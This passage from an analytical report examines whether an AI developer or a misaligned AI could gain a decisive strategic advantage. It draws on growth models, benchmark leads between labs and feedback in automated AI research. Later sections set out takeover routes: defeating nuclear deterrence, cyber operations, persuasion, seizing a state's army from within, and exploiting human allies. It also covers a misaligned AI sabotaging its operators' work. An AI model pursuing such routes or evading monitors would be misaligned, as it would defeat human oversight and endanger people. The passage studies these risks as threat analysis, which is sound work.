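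His figures allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λₓ. Around 78% of these (1,942) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5% and 6% (82) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress only a 10% chance, but accepted everything else in the model, should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time rather than 50%. Even that figure rests on ranges for β and ρ that, as Sytsma acknowledges, have no empirical basis.

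The top of the range for λₓ is also partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that improvements in AI software are currently equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. Multiplying these together gives about 0.5. In the last assumption, Sytsma assumes much of the answer to the question about diffusion that Davidson left open.

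Two other assumptions in Sytsma's model make very large gaps more likely. The first is that followers do not catch up any faster when they are further behind, even though they have more to copy. Sytsma notes that if they did, the gap could level off at some very high value instead of growing forever. The second is that AI can replace human workers in every task.

Above all, the model leaves out loss of control, because Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend and stay under human oversight. He also says that a decisive economic advantage would not by itself allow a bloc to coerce others. His results therefore bear on whether a leading economy could become vastly richer than its rival, which would still fall short of one AI holding essentially all power.

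### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

All of these models start with a leader, but they don't establish how long its lead has to be. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a few months or years might be enough. He was answering people who thought a gradual takeoff would keep competitors close together. They often cited Paul Christiano, who expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

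Kokotajlo accepted this picture and looked at what a long lead would have meant in the industrial era. He suggested that Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could beat planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. So a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. He reasoned that if progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much, and if it is a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

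He then described how a project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets makes progress fastest and adds to its secrets fastest. Leaks and spying would slow this down, but Kokotajlo didn't expect them to become ten or a hundred times more frequent, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. A project with patient investors also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

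In one example, Kokotajlo writes that six months in such a period would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below the 30 years he thinks a conqueror would have needed.

### The step he withdrew

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had failed to distinguish a lead in ideas from a lead in calendar time. A project that is a hundred ideas ahead may be a year ahead when everyone finds a hundred ideas a year, but only a little more than a month ahead when everyone finds a thousand a year.

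He compares two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The two hyperbolic economies behave the same way, with one always ten units of time behind the other. This happens if each project relies only on its own discoveries.

But Kokotajlo thinks a leading project would more realistically get most of its new ideas from public research. If it produced 10% of them itself and took the other 90% from a common pool, its competitors would get most of the same boost. He compares this to a strong wind that supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration and pushes the car behind just as hard. The leader would gain slightly in distance, but its lead in time would shrink dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would then be almost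 as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

The correction removes most of the apparent benefit of speed. Suppose a project is three years ahead before AI speeds up research. Three years of progress at the old rate was never enough to conquer anyone. If research everywhere then becomes ten times as fast, competitors can make the same progress in less than four months. The project is still ahead by only three years of progress at the old rate, unless it has added many discoveries that others can't use. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might.

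Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. In his self-review, he still claims that a lead of between about four months and three years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He also describes an important exception for a takeoff concentrated in one place. If a single corporation made 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. The dispute is then about how much of the leader's progress stays private. That depends partly on how far AI drives research inside the leading laboratories, where outsiders may never see the results.

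### How fast could rivals copy?

Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed this question in 2025 in the comments on Davidson's essay. Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at human speed. If one country's progress were a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete.

Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. An imitator can study an existing product, already knows that it can be made, and would have its own AI to help. He also doubted that spies and hackers account for most of the spread of technology, since companies reveal a great deal through what they publish and sell.

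Kokotajlo had in mind a country with superhuman AI facing others that relied on human engineers, while Davidson assumed that everyone would have powerful AI. When Kokotajlo considered a rival whose AI was six months behind, he expected it to copy the leader's inventions faster than humans could, but much more slowly than the leader produced new ones. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be a very large advantage. He estimated that in an extremely fast software intelligence explosion, it might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter.

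Even so, they disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expects a software explosion to slow down eventually, and the others would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building an economy of robots and factories took many more years, the others would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the growth in software and in industry to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader might already own more than half of the capital that mattered for further growth. He also thinks the leader might use its temporary superiority to sabotage the rival, which could make the gap much longer than six months.

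Davidson thought that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits from anyone who needed its machines, because it could wait a few months and deal with the next AI developer instead. Kokotajlo suggested that a superhuman AI could hack ASML, hire away its staff or buy from its suppliers. Davidson replied that such companies keep important knowledge on offline computers and in people's heads, and that rebuilding their equipment from suppliers' parts would take many months. If the leading AI developer were only six months ahead, that delay could use up most of its lead.

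Kokotajlo's case is therefore strongest if the leader has a long head start and can build factories extremely fast. He thought there was between a 5% and 50% chance that superhuman AIs could develop something as powerful as nanobots (machines on the scale of molecules) in under three months. If factories take longer to build, Davidson's objection looks stronger, because an advantage that lasts months can't keep rivals out of a market for years. Researchers can measure how far ahead the leading developers are and how long their competitors take to match them.

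### When the leader is an AI

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still contain a government, many companies and millions of people with different interests. A company that did so would still have owners, managers and staff. However large the country or company became, no single AI would have captured nearly all power unless it controlled all these people and organizations.

In some ways, an AI would be better placed than a country. Davidson sees poor internal coordination as a major obstacle for countries, because their businesses sell technology that would benefit the country more if they kept it. He expects a company to be more disciplined about this, and an AI that directed all the company's work could be more disciplined still. The AI would also have less to fear from the precedent that worries a bloc of allies, provided that its copies really shared the same goals. Secrets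 would be easier to keep too because, as Kokotajlo pointed out in his exchange with Davidson, once AIs do the research, few humans know anything worth leaking, and a human spy can't get a job as one of the researchers.

Stealing a misaligned AI might also help rivals less than stealing, say, the plans for a jet engine. They may get another copy of the same agent, with the same unintended goals, although they could retrain it or keep it under tighter control.

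An AI would struggle to get started, because hyperbolic growth favors whoever begins with the most and an AI begins with nothing of its own. The chips it runs on, the factories it designs and the money it earns all belong to people who can switch it off. As its company grows, the AI gains power only if it gains influence over what the company does. In the scenario in Kokotajlo's self-review, AIs have already taken over the corporation that built or bought them before it tries to control a government through lobbying and activism. Models of economic growth can help explain what such a corporation might do afterwards, but not how the AIs took it over.

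In Sytsma's model, the whole leading bloc benefits from its lead. But if the bloc's AI were misaligned and pursued its own goals, the people there could end up as powerless as those in the follower bloc, even if they were a hundred times richer in official statistics. A misaligned AI also might not produce such rapid growth. Gillen and Barnett think it might delay or sabotage work that its operators wanted, which would weaken the feedback that was supposed to put its bloc ahead.

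Outgrowing the rest of the world peacefully also takes time. In Sytsma's model, even with an intelligence explosion and AI that could do every job, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times richer than its rival. By then, people in both blocs might have handed so many decisions to AI that humans would no longer be in control.

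## How far ahead leading AI developers are

Researchers measure one AI developer's lead over another mostly by comparing models that people outside the company can use. These comparisons leave out anything a developer keeps to itself, and they show how far ahead companies are rather than individual AI agents.

### The leading companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and 16 other models had taken the lead by June 2026. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

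Companies overtook one another less often than this suggests, because Epoch counts each new leading model, even when it comes from the same company as the last one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Globaia, which runs a dashboard built on Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. Several leads would be moderately longer if only clear differences counted.

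The leading companies are also close together when people judge their models directly. On the Arena leaderboard, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and their votes are used to calculate chess-style ratings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the ratings for March 2026 were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. On the chess scale, a 22-point lead means that Anthropic's model should win about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's. It should win about 61% against DeepSeek's, which was rated 1,424. But votes on single answers may miss differences that matter in longer and harder work, such as running a research project.

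### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how long an ability takes to spread beyond the companies that first had it. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. From 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged three months.

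The result depends on what counts as catching up. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the lag for 2026 rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that level five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5.

A model can be only a short time behind the leaders and still be much less capable if the leaders have just made a big advance. The open models in Epoch's study were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same pattern on a different index in June. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

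According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

The gap in hacking skills matters more for takeover than most other gaps, since these skills could help an AI escape its operators or help others stop it. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), concludes that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

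AISI also uses simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so the headline range somewhat understates V4-Pro's lag. AISI gives these attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

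It is unclear whether this gap is still shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new result that put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The tests differ, so the larger figure does not show that the gap has grown since July. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

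Public benchmarks may make trailing developers' models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with ones whose questions are secret, and suggests that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. But people who run secret tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores. It seems quite possible that open models are really six to eight months behind, which is still a short lag.

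### Why followers keep up

Followers have come close to leaders' earlier models with much less computing power for training. Epoch's data include a speculative estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

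Better training methods explain part of the elevenfold saving. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, it falls by a little less than half in six months, which leaves most of the saving unexplained. Some of the rest may be due to errors in the estimates or tuning to public tests, but followers also benefit from knowing what worked for others.

Publications and staff who change companies spread this knowledge, and so can the models themselves. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, so a leader that sells access to its model may be helping competitors catch up. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, since the answers mostly show what the stronger model can already do. Theft could be even faster, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that result from training, would have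 the finished model at once, although running many copies would take a lot of chips.

Anthropic seems to believe its competitors are close behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, and that it argues a pause by one lab alone would just change who leads.

### Unreleased models and computing power

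A leader could make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself. This would stop distillation, but not theft or the loss of staff. Developers already do this temporarily. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them.

Public rankings can't include unreleased models. Epoch's data give no score for a Google DeepMind mathematics system, which they list as unreleased, or for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a leading company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while an open-weight developer releases its models immediately, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of seven. The measured gap between two leading companies could be too large or too small, because both have unreleased models and outsiders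 don't know whose are better.

Computing power could also widen the gaps, because discovering a method takes more of it than using the method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and training whose results did not directly become part of a product. A company that wants to take the lead has to run its own experiments, while a follower can skip many of them if it learns which ones succeeded.

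If AI systems take over more of the research, experience and talent may matter less and chips may matter more. Unlike researchers, who can leave for a competitor, a data centre stays with its owner. The companies that own the most chips could then run the most AI researchers and test the most ideas. It is unclear how large this advantage already is, because companies publish very little about how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues list this breakdown among the most important missing data.

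### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In Sytsma's simulations, nearly all the very large gaps arose when AI progress sped itself up.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on AI's part in the company's research. Its index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic judged from internal records, including Slack messages, that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work. None of the work had reached AL5, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also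 reports.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Other figures look much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

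These figures can all be right if some parts of the research have hardly sped up. If AI made half of a project ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take 55% as long as before. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into it because Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

Surveys are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research might speed up a great deal before AI does all of it. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that Anthropic does not yet have fully autonomous research.

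### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It would happen if the product of three quantities were greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

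Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They put the third quantity at about 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and Epoch's index. The second quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

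Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. Suppose a company permanently raises its research effort by 1%. Its algorithms eventually become 1% better, the resulting AI adds another 0.6% of effort, that adds 0.36%, and so on, until the total gain approaches 2.5%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

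The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. This conclusion is very sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year when improvements at every stage of training are counted. With that figure and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were also growing tenfold each year, the threshold would return to 15%.

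In 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth examined a more extreme case, a software intelligence explosion in which AI does all the research. Their returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It is essentially the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. If *r* is above 1, that doubled effort more than doubles software efficiency again, and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down. The value in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is 1, the border between the two.

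This argument assumes that twice as much AI labour means twice as much research effort. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose AI labour and experiments contribute equally, so that effort is the square root of one multiplied by the square root of the other. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, doubling AI labour raises effort by only about 41%, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software might loosen this limit by letting the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

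An acceleration could also be brief. If training consisted of two processes that each used half the computing power, and AI could improve only one of them, training would become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process no longer needed any computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

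They also point out that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at anything else. An AI can find out within hours whether a change to an algorithm has helped, but testing a factory design or a political strategy takes longer. A company could then have a runaway lead in AI research, and very high scores on related benchmarks, while its advantage in the wider economy grew slowly.

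### Companies and agents

A company may have a large lead even though no single AI agent within it does. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Whether they would act together is a separate question, but automated systems check their work. One monitor screens every action before it takes place and blocks about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month with a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases.

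A misaligned agent would first face opponents within its own developer, including monitors, older models and perhaps other copies of the same model. A company a year ahead of its competitors may still have a two-month-old model that is nearly as good as its newest one.

There may also be fewer independent AIs than organisations using them. The same model can write software for a bank, answer questions at a ministry and look for intruders on a power company's network. If that model were misaligned, all three organisations might be relying for protection on the system that threatened them. A close race between companies is therefore most useful as a check if defenders use models from different developers. Open-weight models help because their developers can't withdraw them, though a model that is six months behind might miss what a newer one is doing.

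### What a widening lead would look like

The measured gaps are strong evidence that no company is currently far enough ahead for its AI to meet the first alternative. A newly released model usually leads for weeks, and open models reach a similar level within months. Leads this short might still be dangerous if research sped up ten- or a hundredfold, as in Kokotajlo's argument, but Anthropic doesn't think its own research has even doubled in speed. The gaps are much weaker evidence about the next few years, because the feedback is growing and estimates of its strength fall on both sides of the threshold.

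The clearest sign that a leader was pulling away would be its nearest competitor taking longer and longer to match it while the leader sped up. Suppose two companies each gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index, and one is 2.5 points, or two months, ahead. If both speed up equally, the follower stays two months behind, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If only the leader speeds up, to 60 points a year, it is 25 points ahead after six months, and the follower needs another 20 months at its unchanged pace to reach that level. A company holding the record for a year would be a weaker warning sign if competitors kept matching each of its models after two months.

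A company could stop releasing its best models and get far ahead while public rankings still showed a close race. Researchers would need results for unreleased models to detect this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. The most useful record would give the date each developer began using a model internally, the model's score on tests that no developer had seen, and how much faster research went afterwards.

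## Turning a technical lead into control of the world

A developer's lead over its rivals starts as a lead in what its software can do. To turn that into control of the world, the developer would have to disarm or deter the states that have nuclear weapons, get physical things built and moved, and keep whatever it seized. It would also have to finish before others could respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays were widely read in the American government, thinks superintelligence would be enough to gain control of the world. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he predicts that it will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and did not gain control of the world.

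### Defeating nuclear deterrence

A state that can still fire some of its nuclear weapons after an attack can do enough damage in return to outweigh almost any victory. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and national security, calls overcoming that ability to retaliate "a high bar" for anyone who wants complete power over the world.

Pimpale breaks nuclear deterrence into three conditions. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An advantage is decisive only if it removes at least one of these conditions.

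To remove the second condition, an attacker must destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a state has 200 missile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

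AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive the attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report these fears but cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can settle this in advance, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

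The third condition seems less likely to hold if the attacker is an AI. Pimpale points out that threatening cities may not deter terrorists or dictators who don't care about the people in them, and a misaligned AI might not care either. But it would care about power stations and chip factories for as long as it needed them, and a nuclear war would destroy many of those.

### The main routes

Pimpale expects AI to reach technologies people already foresee before it reaches stranger ones. He also thinks an actor nearly certain of success would take the first workable route, because waiting would give competitors time to catch up.

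New military technology is the most direct route. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Using them would require factories, materials, tests and a way to fit them into existing forces. This takes time, and other states may notice. A weapon that has never been used in combat may also fail the first time.

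Some weapons, such as nuclear arsenals, work as threats because everyone knows about them, but others, such as a secret fleet of drones, work only while they stay secret. Pimpale thinks secret weapons are likely to do more harm, because their owner can benefit only by using them. An AI acting against its operators would have to rely on secrecy, at least at first, so it could not win by showing its strength and letting others back down.

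Cyber operations suit an AI better because they need computers and access rather than an army, and they cross borders easily. AI agents have already broken into a real company's systems. But being able to shut down a country's power grid doesn't give an attacker control of the country, and an AI needs electricity too. Defenders can disconnect important systems, keep manual backups and use AI of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, very few cyberattacks have had a large impact.

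An AI might instead gain control of industries that everyone depends on, by outgrowing its competitors or by running so many factories and supply networks that people couldn't manage without it. This approach requires years of peace and a legal system that protects the property of the AI or the company it works through, since a government could stop it by taking the factories.

An AI could gain political influence without weapons, by persuading people. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 research that found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments that have little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government might accept the offer, though it would have good reason to suspect that the AI would betray it later. In a democracy, other parties and other AIs would compete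 for the same voters, and an official who gained power by persuading voters could lose it if a rival persuaded them.

An AI could also seize a state from within, after the government had given AI a large role in running the army, the police and the administration. The AI would then gain an existing army and territory, and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. This route depends on how much authority people have handed over. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions, and they think weaker states that are falling behind might be tempted to build something similar.

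A state can make such a seizure harder by requiring several people to approve important orders, using AI from different developers, and keeping soldiers who can refuse to obey. An AI that still succeeded would control only one state and would have to deal with every other nuclear power.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the United States could have used this monopoly to create a world government. It could have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have persuaded other countries to accept an international authority over nuclear weapons, with itself at the centre.

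Both ideas had supporters. The mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a preventive war, though Russell later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Some senior officers agreed, but Pimpale writes that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The American government tried a version of the peaceful approach in 1946. Under its Baruch plan, an international agency would have controlled nuclear weapons, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union and its allies saw that the others could easily outvote them, and the plan collapsed.

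Dialogue Review claims that a first strike would have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to develop a bomb. This is doubtful. The United States had few bombs at first, and its aircraft would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had also just won a war in which it lost more than twenty million people and much of its industry. After an American strike, its army might well have marched into western Europe. The United States may never have had a decisive strategic advantage, which makes the episode weaker evidence that a country with such an advantage would decline to use it.

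Even a successful war would have killed an enormous number of people. Pimpale quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." When Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet Union already had the bomb, but the United States was still far ahead in the means of delivering it.

### Would an AI be less inhibited?

Bostrom thinks many of the things that restrain governments would not restrain an AI with the same kind of advantage. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of his chapter, quotes his list of them, which includes bounded goals, "confusion and uncertainty", coordination problems and the costs of a takeover.

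His argument about risk starts from the fact that few people would stake everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. Governments likewise rarely risk their whole territory to make it 10% larger. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the second million exactly as much as the first, and would then bet everything on any better-than-even chance of doubling its total. The argument holds for an AI with that kind of goal, but intelligence alone doesn't produce such a goal. An AI that valued each addition less than the one before could be as cautious as a government, and nobody knows which kind of AI training would produce.

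Bostrom also argues that people who seize power have to worry about one another, because even if they win, a smaller group among them may overthrow the rest. Dialogue Review describes an AI as a single coherent entity without this problem. That is plausible for one program on one machine but much less certain for a million copies. An AI that needed human accomplices would also have to worry about informers. There is little sign, though, that fear of a coup stopped American leaders from attacking when they had a nuclear monopoly. They had moral and practical reasons not to attack.

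Uncertainty played a larger part. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still did not believe their monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence. A very capable AI might weigh such evidence better than they did.

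But intelligence can't make up for missing information. Modern War Institute expects AI progress to be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, so an AI could have trouble finding out whether another developer had a better, unreleased system. The AI might not even be sure whether its opportunity to seize power was real or a test set up by its developers.

Bostrom's remaining point is that bombing Soviet cities would have been gravely wrong, whereas an AI with better technology might disarm other countries without killing anyone. If so, a government with the same technology would also have less reason to hold back. The main difference is that an AI might not mind killing people, unless its training had given it an aversion to doing so. It would still mind damage to the machines it ran on. Of the reasons that restrained the United States, the moral ones would probably be the weakest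 for a misaligned AI, but doubts about whether an attack would succeed could be just as strong.

### A conquest that depended on allies

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, an older comparison, gives more support to the idea that a small force could take over quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, suggests that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others in the same way. *The three main doctrines* cites this comparison as an example of how people imagine AI dominance.

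Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell to him two years later. His steel weapons, guns and horses gave him a great advantage, but they were not enough to win by themselves. In 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and inflicted heavy losses on them. Cortés returned with reinforcements and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. By then, smallpox brought from Europe had killed a large part of the city's population.

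The allies supplied soldiers, food and knowledge of the country that Cortés lacked. They had their own good reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and few can have expected the Spaniards to end up ruling them too. An AI might exploit human conflicts in the same way, perhaps by advising one side in a war and making itself indispensable. To outsiders, this would look like a war between countries rather than between humans and machines.

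Today's situation differs in two important ways, though. Tlaxcala could not have known what Spain would do over the following century, while governments today have had plenty of warnings about AI takeover. The Aztecs also had no neighbour whose guns and horses were only slightly worse than Spain's.

### Rivals one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an AI may need a large lead over its rivals to gain a decisive advantage. They imagine AI advancing through a series of capability levels, starting from level 1 today. An AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15, and easily dominate today's world, yet fail against rivals at level 29. People who want their country to win a race to AGI seem to assume instead that some level will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level behind.

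The levels are only an illustration, but they show why a lead of a few months may not be enough. If every developer advances one level a month, a developer four months ahead leads by only four levels.

Some technologies, however, have a threshold. A country a year away from its first atomic bomb still has no bomb. If some level of AI made possible a weapon that the previous level couldn't defend against, a small lead could matter a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to rule this out, and they call it an open question whether anyone could get far enough ahead.

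They give two further reasons for doubt. First, a rival state with enough skill and chips might catch up by stealing the leader's model. Most people place AI companies at 2 or 3 on a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a very capable state. Reaching 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes, and theft would remain a risk until then. Second, a state might sabotage or attack a competitor that was about to pull ahead.

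An intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels of capability before anyone had time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a strong reason for governments not to race, but it doesn't make takeover less likely, because an AI that was far ahead of all others and out of human control might have the advantage itself.

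### Deterrence by sabotage

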